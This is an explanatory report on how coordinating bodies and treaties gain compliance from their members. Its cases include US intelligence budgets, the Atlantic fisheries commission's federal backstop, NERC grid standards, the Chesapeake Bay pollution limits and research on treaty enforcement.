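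### Who holds the money

American intelligence offers a rough test of what happens when a coordinator gains some financial power. From 1947 to 2005 the Director of Central Intelligence ran the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) and was supposed to coordinate the other intelligence agencies. By the usual estimate, the Defense Department controlled about 80 per cent of intelligence spending, including the budgets of the agencies that intercept communications and run spy satellites. The director helped to draw up the overall budget but could not readily move money if the department objected.

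In December 1998 George Tenet, the Director of Central Intelligence, wrote in a memorandum that the United States was at war with Osama bin Laden's network and that he wanted no people or resources spared, either in the CIA or in the other intelligence agencies. The 9/11 Commission concluded in its 2004 report that the memorandum had little overall effect. The head of the National Security Agency thought it applied only to the CIA, and CIA officials thought it was meant for the other agencies. Tenet's lack of control over those agencies' budgets may explain part of this, but the memorandum also did little at the CIA, where he could give orders.

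The Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act of 2004 gave the coordinating job to a new Director of National Intelligence, who does not run the CIA. The director could determine the national intelligence budget and move some money between agencies. But without the department head's agreement, a year's transfers out of an agency had to stay below $150 million and below 5 per cent of its national intelligence funds. The Act also protected the legal responsibilities of department heads, so the Secretary of Defense kept authority over the largest agencies. The effect of these changes is difficult to isolate because the September 11 attacks had already altered every agency's priorities before the new director took office.

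Researchers have tried to identify the effect of money by comparing networks that do similar work. Provan and Milward (1995), in *A Preliminary Theory of Interorganizational Network Effectiveness*, studied services for people with severe mental illness in four American cities: Akron, Albuquerque, Providence and Tucson. They sampled clients in each city, asked the clients, their families and their case managers about matters such as quality of life, symptoms, daily functioning and satisfaction with services, and combined the answers into a score for each network.

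Providence ranked first overall. Its services centred on one dominant provider, and the state controlled the funding directly. Provan and Milward concluded that networks did better when a central organisation tied them together, a funder controlled them directly, the system was stable and resources were ample. Direct control by a funder is close to the financial power that the English boards lacked. But the study covered only four networks, and the best one had several of these advantages at once, so it cannot separate the effects of the four factors.

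*Combining structure, governance, and context* (2015) tested these ideas on 39 Dutch networks called Safety Houses, in which organisations work together to prevent crime. All the effective configurations were centrally integrated, highly stable and at least three years old, and also had either considerable resources or a separate organisation to administer the network. Money and administrative capacity could therefore substitute for each other, which is encouraging for a body that cannot hand out grants but can hire competent staff. For 29 of the networks, the evidence came from interviews with their managers, so it is thinner than the number 39 suggests.

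Neither the English boards nor the California Postsecondary Education Commission had income that was secure against people unhappy with their work. The boards relied on contributions from the agencies they were supposed to challenge. The universities could not cut off the commission's state funding, but the governor did in 2011.

### Members who prefer a weak board

Members often choose how weak their coordinating body will be, even when the law requires them to coordinate. California's groundwater law requires local agencies that share an underground basin to plan together for its sustainable use. It lets them choose how to work together, but a state board can step in if they fail. Milman, Roberts and colleagues (2024), in *Not Whether to Coordinate, But How*, studied 19 severely depleted basins containing 96 agencies. They interviewed representatives of 55 agencies, observed more than 55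 public meetings and read the agencies' signed agreements.

The researchers looked for four worries: losing autonomy, getting an unfair share of the costs, being let down by another agency, and failing to satisfy the state. Agencies in 11 of the 19 basins worried about autonomy. Under half the basins worried about fairness, five about satisfying the state and only two about being let down. The agencies settled on four arrangements:

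| Arrangement | Number of basins |
|---|---|
| All decisions made jointly, with binding force | 7 |
| A limited set of joint decisions, with binding force | 4 |
| A limited set of non-binding joint decisions, with a target for each agency | 4 |
| Discussion only | 4 |

In six of the seven basins where agencies made all decisions jointly, the agencies were not worried about autonomy. Agencies in the seventh were worried, but its groundwater was badly depleted and it had few other sources of water. They accepted joint control because they did not expect to satisfy the state without it. Agencies in all eight basins with non-binding arrangements worried about autonomy. Where the agencies only held discussions, at least one had insisted on complete independence, which limited what the others could do.

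Milman and colleagues had expected agencies that feared being let down to demand binding rules, as the repeated game in the previous section would suggest. In both basins where agencies had this fear, they chose non-binding arrangements. With only two cases this may be chance, but it is plausible that an agency that distrusts its neighbours would not want to be tied to them. After the main research ended, agencies in four of the 19 basins broke with their neighbours. Some withdrew from a joint plan or refused to sign it, and others sent the state information that contradicted what their neighbours had submitted.

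International aid organisations also protect their autonomy when they coordinate. Since 2005 the United Nations and its partners have organised much of their emergency response in "clusters", each covering a field such as health, water or logistics. A lead agency supports each cluster and a coordinator runs it in the affected country, but members keep their own budgets and programmes. Knox Clarke and Campbell (2015), in *Exploring Coordination in Humanitarian Clusters*, used a questionnaire, interviews and earlier research to study how closely cluster members work together in practice.

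They distinguished three levels of coordination. In communication, organisations exchange information and use it as they like. In alignment, they adjust their work to what others are doing, for example by moving to a district that nobody covers. In collaboration, they agree on objectives and accept less freedom to act alone. The clusters overwhelmingly worked at the level of alignment, even on activities that sounded collaborative. Members planned their own projects and then assembled them into a "joint" strategy, and they seldom used joint needs assessments to design their programmes.

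Knox Clarke and Campbell do not regard this as a failure. Members gained information, guidance, contacts and legitimacy from alignment, and gave up only a little time and freedom. For most purposes, the drawbacks of closer collaboration outweighed its benefits for them. This is a reasonable account of the members' interests, but alignment may not be best for people in a disaster, who might gain from a single plan that every aid organisation dislikes.

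The clusters worked better when their discussions were connected to what donors did. Members have a better reason to attend and share their plans if the discussion may affect their funding. Money can also cause problems within a cluster. To limit them, Knox Clarke and Campbell recommend keeping the lead agency's own priorities, including its role as a donor, separate from the cluster, and having a coordinator who is independent of that agency. Otherwise members may suspect that the coordinator is steering money towards the agency's favourites.

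They found no evidence that a cluster's size affected the quality of coordination, possibly because large clusters split into smaller groups. This counts slightly against Provan and Kenis's prediction that networks run by all their members work only when they are small, although clusters are not a pure case of that form because they have lead agencies and coordinators.

### Joint work without orders

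Organisations can sometimes achieve a great deal together with nobody in overall command. Andrea Strimling Yodsampa studied cooperation between American soldiers, diplomats and aid officials in Afghanistan from 2001 to 2009, in work summarised by the IBM Center for The Business of Government (2014). The Defense Department, the State Department and the aid agency USAID had different priorities, timetables and chains of command, and the military had far more money and people. Coordination often failed, and Yodsampa looked for what was different when it succeeded.

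Sharing offices helped, since people who worked in the same building exchanged information and learned what the other agencies were good at. Where that was impossible, regular meetings could provide some of the same benefits. At Bagram, a large military base, civilian and military leaders met for a full day every month to analyse problems and plan together. General David Rodriguez could give orders to the officers but not to the civilians, so he and his civilian counterparts had to lead the process by persuasion. This kind of joint planning contributed to coordinated work on roads, among other things.

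Where coordination failed, many USAID officers in the field had no authority to make decisions or allocate money, so they could not respond quickly even when they agreed with their military colleagues. Military officers could spend large sums on local projects, but their incentives rewarded spending quickly, and their superiors rarely held them accountable for long-term results. Many provincial teams therefore acted independently, duplicating civilian projects or working against them. Wood later reached a similar conclusion about English child protection, that representatives need authority within their own organisations. Yodsampa adds that they also need a reason to use it for joint work.

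Unlike most members of coordinating bodies, these agencies had a common superior. The president could in principle overrule all three, and Congress funded them. An aid charity and a UN agency have no such superior, and neither do two competing companies. Yodsampa's study is therefore better evidence about cooperation within a government than between fully independent organisations.

The European Observatory on Health Systems and Policies' *Interdepartmental units and committees* describes committees of officials from several departments as inexpensive, since they need no major reorganisation, and able to apply steady pressure on departments over time. They can help with gathering evidence, coordinating policy, monitoring and writing guidance, but are less useful for resolving political conflict. If that is true of departments under one cabinet, a board of independent agencies is unlikely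 to resolve such conflict any better.

England had some success with joint work on individual cases. Wood praised Channel, a programme in which police, social workers, schools and health staff identify young people at risk of being drawn into extremism and plan support for them. He thought it showed that agencies could cooperate under a light framework. He was more cautious about multi-agency safeguarding hubs, which bring agencies together to identify children at risk. Senior police officers liked them, but others doubted that they worked, and he recommended a review. Agencies cooperate more easily on a named child than on a budget, because everyone can see what the child needs and each agency usually sees its contribution as part of its own job.

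Research on school networks also counts against the idea that central control is necessary. *Network Effectiveness in Context* identifies three combinations of conditions associated with greater student achievement, and two of them include decentralised governance. One of the two covers larger networks with fewer resources, whose members concentrated on learning from one another. Members can do this without anyone losing out, so such a network has little need for a body that can settle disputes.

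### Which tasks need more power

The earlier distinction between matching problems and temptation problems explains much of this pattern. Boards without administrative or financial power can keep their members meeting, exchanging general information and writing common guidance, because each member gains something and gives up little. Some of the groundwater agencies that refused to make policy together still shared basin monitoring. One interviewee told Milman and colleagues that there were "benefits to not doing things four times". Members of the aid clusters also gained something from taking part while giving up little.

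Members share information less readily when doing so is against their interests. English schools had a legal duty to answer the boards' requests but did not always do so, and California's universities took years to hand over student records that a law required. A board that reports plenty of information sharing may be receiving only what its members are happy to send. Judging its influence requires knowing whether they also send it records that embarrass them.

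Moving money is harder still, because whatever one member gains, another must provide. The English agencies argued over contributions under a statutory board and still had funding problems under a joint duty. The farming interests in one Californian basin disagreed about whose land should go dry, and their agencies dealt with this by giving each a fixed allocation of groundwater. That solution needed agreement only once, but a budget that must be shared out every year reopens the dispute each time, and a body that cannot impose a settlement has to wait for its members to agree.

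Conflicts over policy are difficult for the same reason, and also because a single determined member can often block the others. In the Californian basins where one agency insisted on independence, the neighbours' wish to work more closely made no difference. *Do Networks Really Work?* (Provan and Milward, 2001) suggests why such refusals can last. People with a stake in an agency may prefer mediocre services from an organisation they understand and control to better services that several agencies provide together.

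This record is weaker evidence for giving boards more power than it might seem. Members who value their independence tend to create weak boards, and they would probably resist strong ones. If weak boards perform badly, the cause may be their members' reluctance, and adding powers could lead those members to resist more quietly. Comparing weak boards with strong ones cannot show whether weak powers or reluctant members are the cause unless someone outside the network decided which powers each board got.

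Governments also tend to review boards that are in trouble, and reviewers hear most from people with complaints. Boards that work tolerably well without power get less attention. Reforms usually change several things at once. The 2017 Act changed the legal duty, the number of responsible agencies and the arrangements for scrutiny, so better practice afterwards could have come from any of them. Its failure to end the funding problems is easier to interpret, because a joint duty was supposed to help with them.

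Good evidence on outcomes is scarcer than evidence on how boards operate. In 2001 Provan and Milward thought it premature to conclude that public networks were effective, because so few studies had compared networks and linked them to results. The Dutch and Californian studies are larger than most, but the Californian one explains which arrangements agencies chose and does not test whether any of them saved water. Researchers can say with some confidence which jobs powerless boards find difficult, but they have much less evidence on how many of those jobs a board with a particular power would have done.

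## What changes when a government stands ready to enforce?

Following one body through a change in its powers avoids some of the problems of comparing weak boards with strong ones. Three American bodies relied for years on their members' goodwill before they gained a government backstop: a fisheries commission for the Atlantic states, the organisation that writes reliability rules for the electricity grid, and the partnership trying to clean up Chesapeake Bay.

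### Closing a state's fishery

American states control fishing within three miles of their coasts. Striped bass spawn mainly in Chesapeake Bay and migrate as far north as Maine, so a state that limits its own catch may only be leaving more fish for its neighbours' boats. The 15 Atlantic states formed the Atlantic States Marine Fisheries Commission (ASMFC) in the early 1940s to manage such shared stocks. Each state sends three commissioners and has one vote. According to ASMFC's *Commissioner Manual* (2025), compliance with the commission's plans was voluntary before 1984.

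Commercial landings of striped bass fell from 15 million pounds in 1973 to 2.9 million in 1984, according to the Senate Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation's *Atlantic Striped Bass Conservation Act Amendments of 1997* (1997). A federal study concluded that habitat damage had contributed to the decline but that fishing had to fall substantially. The Commission wrote a plan in 1981, but *From Catastrophe to Recovery*, an account from the American Fisheries Society, calls it "mostly ineffective" until Congress made it binding.

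Congress did so in the Atlantic Striped Bass Conservation Act of 1984, which let the federal government close the striped bass fishery of any state that failed to carry out the plan. A second law, the Atlantic Coastal Fisheries Cooperative Management Act of 1993, extended the arrangement to all the Commission's plans and authorised up to $10 million a year for the work. Appelman (2024), in *Procedures for the Atlantic Coastal Fisheries Cooperative Management Act Federal Noncompliance Review*, sets out how the federal fisheries service handles a case under the 1993 Act:

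1. The Commission finds that a state has not implemented or enforced a mandatory part of a plan, and notifies the federal government within ten working days.
2. The Secretary of Commerce has 30 days to decide whether the state failed in its responsibilities and, if so, whether the missing measures are necessary to conserve the fishery. The state can ask for a meeting to put its case.
3. If the answer to both questions is yes, the Secretary must close the fishery in that state's waters, on a date no more than six months away.
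4. When the state complies, the Commission withdraws its finding and the Secretary, if satisfied, ends the closure.

The U.S. Code requires the Commission to give the state an explicit list of what it must do. The Secretary cannot refuse a closure because it would hurt the state's economy, but can consider the economy when choosing the date.

The states changed their behaviour quickly after 1984. In stages, they raised the minimum age of striped bass that fishers could catch from two years to eight, so that nearly all females could spawn first. The number of females on Maryland's spawning grounds doubled between 1985 and 1988, and the Commission declared the coastal stocks recovered in 1995. By late 1997 the federal government had used its power over striped bass only once, to close New Jersey's fishery for six days in 1990.

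The government's readiness to enforce was one of several causes of the recovery. Some states went further than the plan required and closed their fisheries completely (ASMFC 2023). Hatcheries released young fish into Chesapeake Bay, and *From Catastrophe to Recovery* also credits favourable environmental conditions. But a state that closed its fishery after 1984 had less reason to fear that its neighbours would catch the fish it spared.

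The same legal power has not guaranteed healthy stocks since. ASMFC (2026) lists striped bass as overfished again, with a 2029 rebuilding deadline. Weakfish have been depleted since 2003, and high natural mortality is preventing their recovery. Northern shrimp numbers are at about their lowest on record even though the Commission has kept the fishery closed since 2014, which shows that a stock can fail to recover even when states comply fully with a fishing ban.

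### One Secretary, two decisions

In 2017 the Commission required cuts in the recreational catch of summer flounder, a flatfish that fishers were taking too fast. New Jersey refused to raise its minimum size to 19 inches and proposed 18 inches with a 104-day season. It argued that under its plan anglers would throw back fewer undersized fish, some of which die. The Office of Congressman Frank Pallone made this case in *Pallone Supports NJ's Flounder Recommendations in Letter to Commerce Secretary* (2017). The Commission's technical committee projected that New Jersey's rules would add 93,800 fish to the catch. Every other state voted to find New Jersey out of compliance. Two of them had adopted the common rules after the Commission rejected their own alternatives.

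Commerce Secretary Wilbur Ross declined to act. He accepted that New Jersey would exceed its harvest target, but thought its rules would probably keep total flounder deaths in its waters at a level consistent with the conservation goal. His reasoning had some basis, because a discarded fish that dies is as much a loss to the stock as one an angler takes home. But he had overruled the Commission's technical experts and all the other member states. ASMFC (2017) protested that no Secretary had rejected one of its findings since 1984. One Angler's Voyage (2023), a blog about fish conservation, attributes the decision to ties between New Jersey's governor and the Trump administration, without direct evidence.

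In the 2025 assessment, the flounder stock was neither overfished nor undergoing overfishing. This is weak evidence about whether Ross was right, because one state's extra catch in one summer has only a small effect on the size of a coastal stock.

Two years later the Commission referred Virginia to him over its menhaden fishery. Menhaden are small oily fish that striped bass and other predators eat, and the company Omega Protein catches them in Chesapeake Bay for industrial processing. In 2017 the Commission cut the limit on this catch from 87,216 to 51,000 tonnes. Virginia's legislature, which then controlled the fishery, did not adopt the new limit. The Commission held off while catches stayed below the limit, but in 2019 the company exceeded it by about 15,000 tonnes.

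Virginia's own delegates voted three times to find their state out of compliance. The governor wrote that closure would best bring about responsible management. Ross agreed and set the closure for 17 June 2020, the latest date the law allowed, according to the Federal Register (2019), the government's official journal. He chose that date because the catch had never come close to the limit by mid-June and the legislature needed time to act. Virginia adopted the limit before the closure took effect and gave control of the fishery to its marine regulator. According to ASMFC, the state also cut its 2020 limit to about 36,000 tonnes to make up for the excess.

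The condition of the fish doesn't explain why Ross acted in one case and not the other. Fishers were overfishing the flounder, and its spawning stock was only 16 per cent above the threshold for an overfished stock. The menhaden stock was not overfished, and Ross justified closing that fishery by the importance of menhaden as food for other species. The clearest difference is that New Jersey fought the finding and Virginia's governor welcomed it. In Virginia, the backstop helped one part of the state government against another. It may not have been the only cause, because control of the legislature also changed parties after the November 2019 election.

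The procedure also lets a state profit from a breach. According to One Angler's Voyage, New York kept looser flounder rules in 2004 than the Commission's plan allowed, then adopted compliant ones on 30 July, shortly before a closure would have begun. Its anglers had already fished under the looser rules for three months. The law doesn't allow a retroactive closure, so a state can avoid any penalty by complying just before the closure begins. The blog proposes deducting the extra catch from a state's later limits, perhaps at 125 or 150 per cent. It also claims that Virginia faced no penalty, but the state's reduced limit for 2020 contradicts this.

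### The Gulf states' commission

The Gulf States Marine Fisheries Commission, which five states formed in 1949, has no comparable government enforcement behind its plans. Its *Compact* lets it investigate and recommend laws to governors and legislatures, but does not limit the states' own powers. Under its *Interjurisdictional Fisheries Program*, experts from the states write management plans together, and the Commission sends them to each state "for their consideration of adoption and implementation". It then reviews progress every year, so it has some means of exposing a state that ignores a plan.

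The species differ too much for this to be a clean natural experiment. The Gulf commission's programme covers species such as oysters, blue crabs and spotted seatrout. Oysters do not migrate and spotted seatrout mostly stay near their home estuary, so a state that protects them keeps much of the benefit. The Gulf states may have managed without a backstop because they had less temptation to cheat. A fair comparison would need similar migratory species on both coasts.

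Barrows, Murray and Buckel (2023), in *Do Federally-Managed Fish Species Have a Better Stock Status Than State-Managed Species?*, compared Atlantic stocks under different managers. On average, federally managed stocks had better fishing mortality ratios than a combined group of stocks managed by the Atlantic commission and four individual states. Federal law requires annual catch limits and rebuilding plans, which may explain the difference. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the Commission's backstop, but a plan can be lax even when a government stands ready to enforce it.

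### Rules for the electricity grid

The North American Electric Reliability Council (NERC) began in 1968, after a 1965 blackout cut power to about 30 million people in the north-east. Utilities share a grid, so a failure in one company's area can spread to others within minutes. Each utility benefits when its neighbours keep spare capacity, train operators and trim trees near power lines, but saves money by neglecting these things itself. NERC wrote operating rules for its members but could not fine those who broke them.

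On 14 August 2003 three high-voltage lines in Ohio failed after touching trees that their owner, FirstEnergy, had allowed to grow too tall. The company's alarm software had also failed, and its operators did not realise how serious the situation was. The failures spread and cut off power to about 50 million people in the United States and Canada. A joint US–Canadian inquiry reported in April 2004 that violations of NERC's rules had contributed directly to the blackout. Its first recommendation was to make the rules mandatory, with penalties.

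NERC had been asking Congress for mandatory standards since the late 1990s, when competition between electricity companies had begun to strain voluntary cooperation. The Energy Policy Act of 2005 provided for them, and the first 83 took effect in June 2007. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), the government's energy regulator, must approve each standard. It can send a standard back or order NERC to write one on a particular subject, but cannot write one itself. NERC and its regional organisations investigate violations and can impose fines, which originally went up to $1 million per violation per day. FERC can review a fine, but if it does nothing, the fine takes effect after 30 days.

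NERC therefore gained its own power to impose fines, much as the securities industry's self-regulator has, and a secure income from FERC-approved charges on electricity users. In 2009 Florida Power & Light agreed to pay $25 million over a 2008 blackout. In 2019 NERC announced a $10 million penalty for 127 violations of its cybersecurity standards by a company that the press identified as Duke Energy.

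These figures show that NERC uses its power, but not whether violations became rarer, since nobody counted them the same way before 2007. Utilities now report many violations themselves, so a rising count may mean better reporting. So many cases accumulated that in 2011 NERC began letting companies correct minor problems without a penalty.

Reliability is also hard to compare. North America has not had a blackout on the scale of 2003 since then, but the 1965 and 2003 blackouts were 38 years apart, and the rules were voluntary for most of that time. The 23 years since 2003 are therefore weak evidence that enforcement improved reliability. Ordinary power cuts are more frequent but don't help much, because about nine in ten begin on local distribution lines that NERC's standards do not cover.

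In February 2011, cold weather disabled many power plants in Texas. Staff from FERC and NERC recommended better preparation for winter, and NERC published voluntary guidance. In February 2021, a colder storm disabled plants again. The grid operator cut off up to 20,000 megawatts of demand to avoid a complete collapse, more than 4.5 million homes and businesses lost power, and more than 200 people died. NERC's first mandatory cold-weather standards took effect in 2023.

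A body with the power to fine still relied on voluntary guidance for ten years to address a known danger. A new standard normally needs a two-thirds majority in an industry ballot, so the companies facing the cost of a rule help decide whether to adopt it.

### Limits on pollution in Chesapeake Bay

Nitrogen and phosphorus from sewage, farms and streets feed algae in Chesapeake Bay. When the algae die, their decay uses up oxygen that fish and crabs need. Maryland, Virginia, Pennsylvania, the District of Columbia and the federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) signed a short agreement in 1983 to work on the problem together. In 1987 they promised to cut both nutrients by 40 per cent by 2000, but missed the target. In 2000 they promised to clean the Bay enough to take it off the federal list of polluted waters by 2010, but missed that target too.

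In December 2010 the EPA set pollution limits under the Clean Water Act for the six states in the Chesapeake Bay watershed and the District of Columbia. The limits required cuts of about 25 per cent in nitrogen, 24 per cent in phosphorus and 20 per cent in sediment. The states had to write detailed plans and have all the necessary measures in place by 2025. The EPA threatened that if a state fell short, it would object to the state's pollution permits, demand permits from more sources, tighten limits on sewage plants or withhold grants. It carried out part of this threat at once, tightening the limits for New York's sewage plants, Pennsylvania's urban stormwater and West Virginia's livestock farms because it thought those states' plans were too weak.

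Farms are the largest source of nitrogen in the Bay, but the Clean Water Act gives the EPA little direct power over most of their pollution, which is fertiliser and manure that rain washes off fields. If a state's farmers miss their share of the cuts, the EPA's main option is to punish the state's sewage plants and towns. Sewage plants met their 2025 goals about ten years early, but this progress began before the federal limits. Maryland had been charging households a fee to upgrade its plants since 2004.

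Pennsylvania was the hardest case. Its main river supplies about half of the Bay's fresh water, but the state has no shoreline on the Bay, so much of the benefit of its spending goes to Maryland and Virginia. In 2015 the EPA withheld about $3 million in grants from Pennsylvania and released the money after the state produced a new strategy. In 2019 the state submitted a plan that would achieve only about three-quarters of its nitrogen target, and the EPA did not impose serious consequences. The head of the EPA's Bay office then said the limits were an aspiration and were not enforceable in themselves. Maryland, Virginia, Delaware and the District of Columbia sued the EPA in 2020 to make it act, and in a 2023 settlement the EPA agreed to scrutinize Pennsylvania more closely.

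According to a computer model, the measures the states had put in place by 2023 should achieve all the required cut in sediment, but only 67 per cent of the cut in phosphorus and 57 per cent of the cut in nitrogen. The share of the Bay meeting water-quality standards rose from about 27 per cent in the mid-1980s to 42 per cent in 2015–17, then fell to about 30 per cent in 2020–22. The partners missed the 2025 deadline and, in December 2025, adopted a revised agreement with targets for 2040.

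### How much credit does the backstop deserve?

The four bodies differ in what they must ask a government to do:

| Body | What it can do itself | What it needs a government to do |
|---|---|---|
| Atlantic fisheries commission | Write plans that bind states; find a state out of compliance | Close the state's fishery |
| Gulf fisheries commission | Study stocks; write and recommend plans; review progress | Adopt and enforce any rule, state by state |
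| NERC, since 2007 | Write standards; investigate; fine | Approve the standards; review fines |
| Chesapeake Bay partnership | Agree targets; estimate and publish progress | Set legal limits; refuse permits; withhold grants |

Governments tend to create backstops after disasters, so before-and-after comparisons tend to overstate their effect. Congress acted after striped bass landings had collapsed, and again after the August 2003 blackout, the largest in North American history. Some improvement was likely anyway, because a disaster also frightens members into doing more. After the blackout, utilities had good reason to trim their trees whether or not anyone could fine them.

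Backstops also tend to come with other help. The 1993 Act authorised closures and also funding for the Atlantic commission, and the 2005 Act gave NERC a secure income. Some of the apparent effect of enforcement may therefore be due to money.

Many of the members wanted a backstop. NERC asked for one, and nine East Coast governors supported the finding against Virginia. These cases are therefore good evidence that a backstop can help a willing majority deal with a few holdouts, but much weaker evidence about whether a government could make a commitment work when most members oppose it.

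The timing of individual decisions is better evidence than the trends. Good weather can help a fish stock recover, but it can't explain why New York changed its flounder rules just before a closure. A change of party could instead explain Virginia's decision, though the state also had a deadline to meet. Such cases support a claim about compliance, which is narrower than a claim that fish became more plentiful or the grid more reliable.

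The fact that a government rarely uses its power doesn't by itself show whether the threat works. One closure of a striped bass fishery in 13 years could mean that the threat worked or that the states had little wish to break the rules. Compliance depends more on how likely members think the government is to act. In the repeated game described earlier, if a government acts on only a share *p* of detected breaches, the expected penalty falls from *F* to *pF*. With *T* = 7 and a detection rate of 0.8, compliance required an expected penalty of 3. The penalty itself must therefore be 6 if the government acts half the time, and 30 if it acts one time in ten.

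A legislature can fix *F* in law, but *p* depends on officials who may change with an election. Members can also revise their estimate of *p*. After the New Jersey decision, the Atlantic commission's chairman feared for its ability to conserve its other stocks. It is impossible to tell whether Virginia's legislators held out longer because they had seen New Jersey succeed.

A coordinating body can depend less on officials' willingness to act if its penalties take effect by default. A NERC fine takes effect unless FERC intervenes, so the penalty stands even if the regulator is indifferent. But a state's fishery stays open unless the Commerce Secretary finds against the state, and Pennsylvania kept its grants and permits unless the EPA chose to challenge them. In both of those cases, the federal government could avoid a dispute with the state by doing nothing.

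## Do treaties without penalties change what states do?

No government stands above the states that sign a treaty, so there is usually nobody to do what the Commerce Secretary does for the Atlantic fisheries commission. Few treaties let their members fine one another either. Yet states seem to keep most of their treaty commitments. In the 1990s, some scholars of international law and politics concluded from this that penalties are mostly unnecessary, while others suspected that states avoid making commitments that would need them.

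### Help and dialogue instead of sanctions

In *On Compliance*, Chayes and Chayes (1993) made the best-known case against relying on penalties. They assumed that states generally tend to keep their treaties, but admitted that nobody could prove it. Iraq, for example, had invaded Iran and Kuwait but respected its borders with Turkey, Jordan and Saudi Arabia, and there is no obvious way to measure its overall compliance. Chayes and Chayes still thought the assumption plausible, partly because governments don't have time to reconsider every commitment, so officials usually follow the existing rule. States also help write the treaties they sign and can refuse any that don't suit them. They often negotiate the wording for years, which suggests that they expect it to constrain them.

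Chayes and Chayes thought that a state that breaks a commitment has seldom decided to cheat. Sometimes the rule is unclear. The 1972 treaty on anti-ballistic missile (ABM) systems required the United States and the Soviet Union to put new early-warning radars on the edge of their territory. The Soviet Union placed some up to 400 kilometres from the border, and it was debatable whether this broke the rule.

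Some states break treaty commitments because they cannot do what they promised. Four years after the signing of the Montreal Protocol, only about half its members had fully reported their consumption of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which damage the ozone layer. Most of the others were developing countries that needed technical help to collect the figures. A state may also need time, because changing how factories and power stations work can take years.

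Penalties do little to clarify an ambiguous rule or to help a state that lacks the means to comply. Chayes and Chayes instead recommended better ways of settling what a rule means, money and expertise for states that lack them, and enough openness for members to see what the others are doing. For the remaining cases they relied on "jawboning", in which members keep making an offender explain itself until it runs out of excuses. Their main example is a radar that the Soviet Union built near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, about 700 kilometres from the nearest border, although the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty allowed new early-warning radars only along the border. After years of argument, the Soviet government admitted the breach and agreed to remove the radar, and the treaty stayed in force throughout. They thought members should aim to keep breaches at a tolerable level, much as the police ignore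 drivers who go slightly over the speed limit.

Chayes and Chayes considered sanctions costly, hard to organise and of doubtful use, an argument they developed in their 1995 book, *The New Sovereignty*. But several of the successes they cited involved a threat. The United States made progress on future arms agreements depend on the Soviet Union dismantling its Krasnoyarsk radar. Japan accepted a temporary halt to whaling after the United States threatened trade sanctions, and agreed to ban ivory imports amid hints of similar sanctions. Chayes and Chayes allowed for coercion in flagrant cases, so part of the dispute is about how common those cases are.

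### Easy promises

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, agree that compliance is generally high and enforcement rare, but reject the conclusion that enforcement matters little. They imagine a school board member who wants to know whether cutting rehearsals has harmed her district's orchestras. She attends fifteen concerts there and fifteen in a district that made no cuts, and hears few mistakes in either. But an orchestra with less time to rehearse can choose easier pieces, so she can't judge the value of rehearsing from the number of mistakes unless she allows for the difficulty of the music.

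States choose which treaties to join, and seldom spend years negotiating one they expect members to break. Downs and colleagues argue that most treaties therefore require little change from what states would have done anyway, and that states keep them without any threat of punishment because they would gain little by breaking them.

They illustrate this with a model of two states that both start with tariffs of 100 per cent and agree to cut them. If one cheats, the other raises its own tariffs for a time. The threat of two periods of retaliation is enough to keep both states to a cut of 5 per cent, but even the threat of permanent retaliation cannot keep them to a cut of more than about 37 per cent. The exact figures depend on the payoffs they chose, but the pattern is the same as in the repeated game described earlier.

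Evidence could in principle separate the two views. If Chayes and Chayes are right, members should keep many deep treaties without enforcement, and breaches should come mainly from states that are confused or poor. If Downs and colleagues are right, deep treaties without enforcement should be rare or often broken, rich states should be among the offenders, and treaties should gain stronger penalties as they deepen.

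Downs and colleagues looked for these patterns in arms control and trade. The 1972 interim agreement on strategic arms froze land-based missile launchers at roughly the number each side already had or was building. SALT II, its successor, would have let the total number of nuclear weapons grow by 50 to 70 per cent.

Trade commitments did become much deeper, and their enforcement grew too. Under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), a country that lost a dispute could veto the ruling, and members authorised retaliation only once. The World Trade Organization (WTO), which took over in 1995, adopts rulings unless all its members agree to reject them. Since December 2019, however, the United States has kept the WTO's appeal court without enough judges to hear cases, so a losing country can block a ruling by appealing. The United States has since raised many tariffs far above its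 agreed limits, though a working court probably would not have stopped it.

Many breaches of the GATT also looked deliberate. Downs and colleagues list European subsidies to oilseed producers, American sugar quotas and Japanese limits on beef imports. The governments responsible were rich, understood the rules and wanted to protect their producers.

This evidence is suggestive, but Downs and colleagues picked these cases as counterexamples rather than sampling treaties at random. Some treaties count against their theory. Between 1987 and 1991, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to deep cuts in missiles, conventional forces and nuclear warheads, without penalties for cheating. Downs and colleagues reply that the Soviet Union then collapsed, so nobody knows how many weapons it would otherwise have kept. That is fair, but a similar reply could defend their theory against almost any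 treaty that seems to contradict it, because judging a treaty's depth always requires a guess about what states would have done without it.

Both sides cite oil tankers as an example. From 1954 an international treaty limited how much oil a tanker could discharge at sea with its ballast water. Nobody could watch captains in mid-ocean, and discharges were three to thirty times the legal limit. In 1978 the members began to require separate ballast tanks, which keep the oil and water apart. Inspectors could check for the tanks in port, and compliance rose to almost 100 per cent even though the tanks were expensive.

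Chayes and Chayes credit a rule that was easy to monitor. Downs and colleagues note that ports could also turn away or detain a ship without the right certificate, and that a day's detention cost its operator about $20,000. Detection and penalties improved together, so we cannot tell from this case which mattered more. In the repeated game their effects multiply, so it may make little sense to ask which one was responsible.

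Downs and colleagues also concede that changes in technology, prices and ideas have done more for cooperation than enforcement and dispute settlement combined. They defend penalties partly because policymakers know more about using them than about changing prices or ideas.

### What 224 studies found

Dozens of researchers have since estimated the effects of particular treaties. Hoffman, Baral and colleagues (*International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects*, 2022) searched 24,096 records and found 224 quantitative studies of treaties with more than two members. They could combine the results of 82 of these, and analysed 53 treaties.

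The studies measured outcomes as different as trade, health and child labour, so the researchers put the results on one scale by converting them to Z-statistics. A Z-statistic is normally an estimate divided by its standard error, a measure of the estimate's uncertainty. It therefore depends on the precision of the estimate as well as the size of the effect, and a tiny effect in a huge dataset can score as high as a large effect in a small dataset.

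Researchers found that only treaties on trade and finance consistently had their intended effects. On average, treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian matters, the sea or security had no measurable benefit. In *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, a summary for policymakers, Poirier and Hoffman report that the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child had the most harmful associations of any treaty, including worse human rights practices and more child labour.

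For treaties outside trade and finance, the researchers also compared provisions for complaints, oversight, transparency and enforcement. They defined enforcement as consequences such as financial sanctions or expulsion. Only treaties with enforcement did better. This favours Downs and colleagues over Chayes and Chayes, who placed much of their confidence in openness and review.

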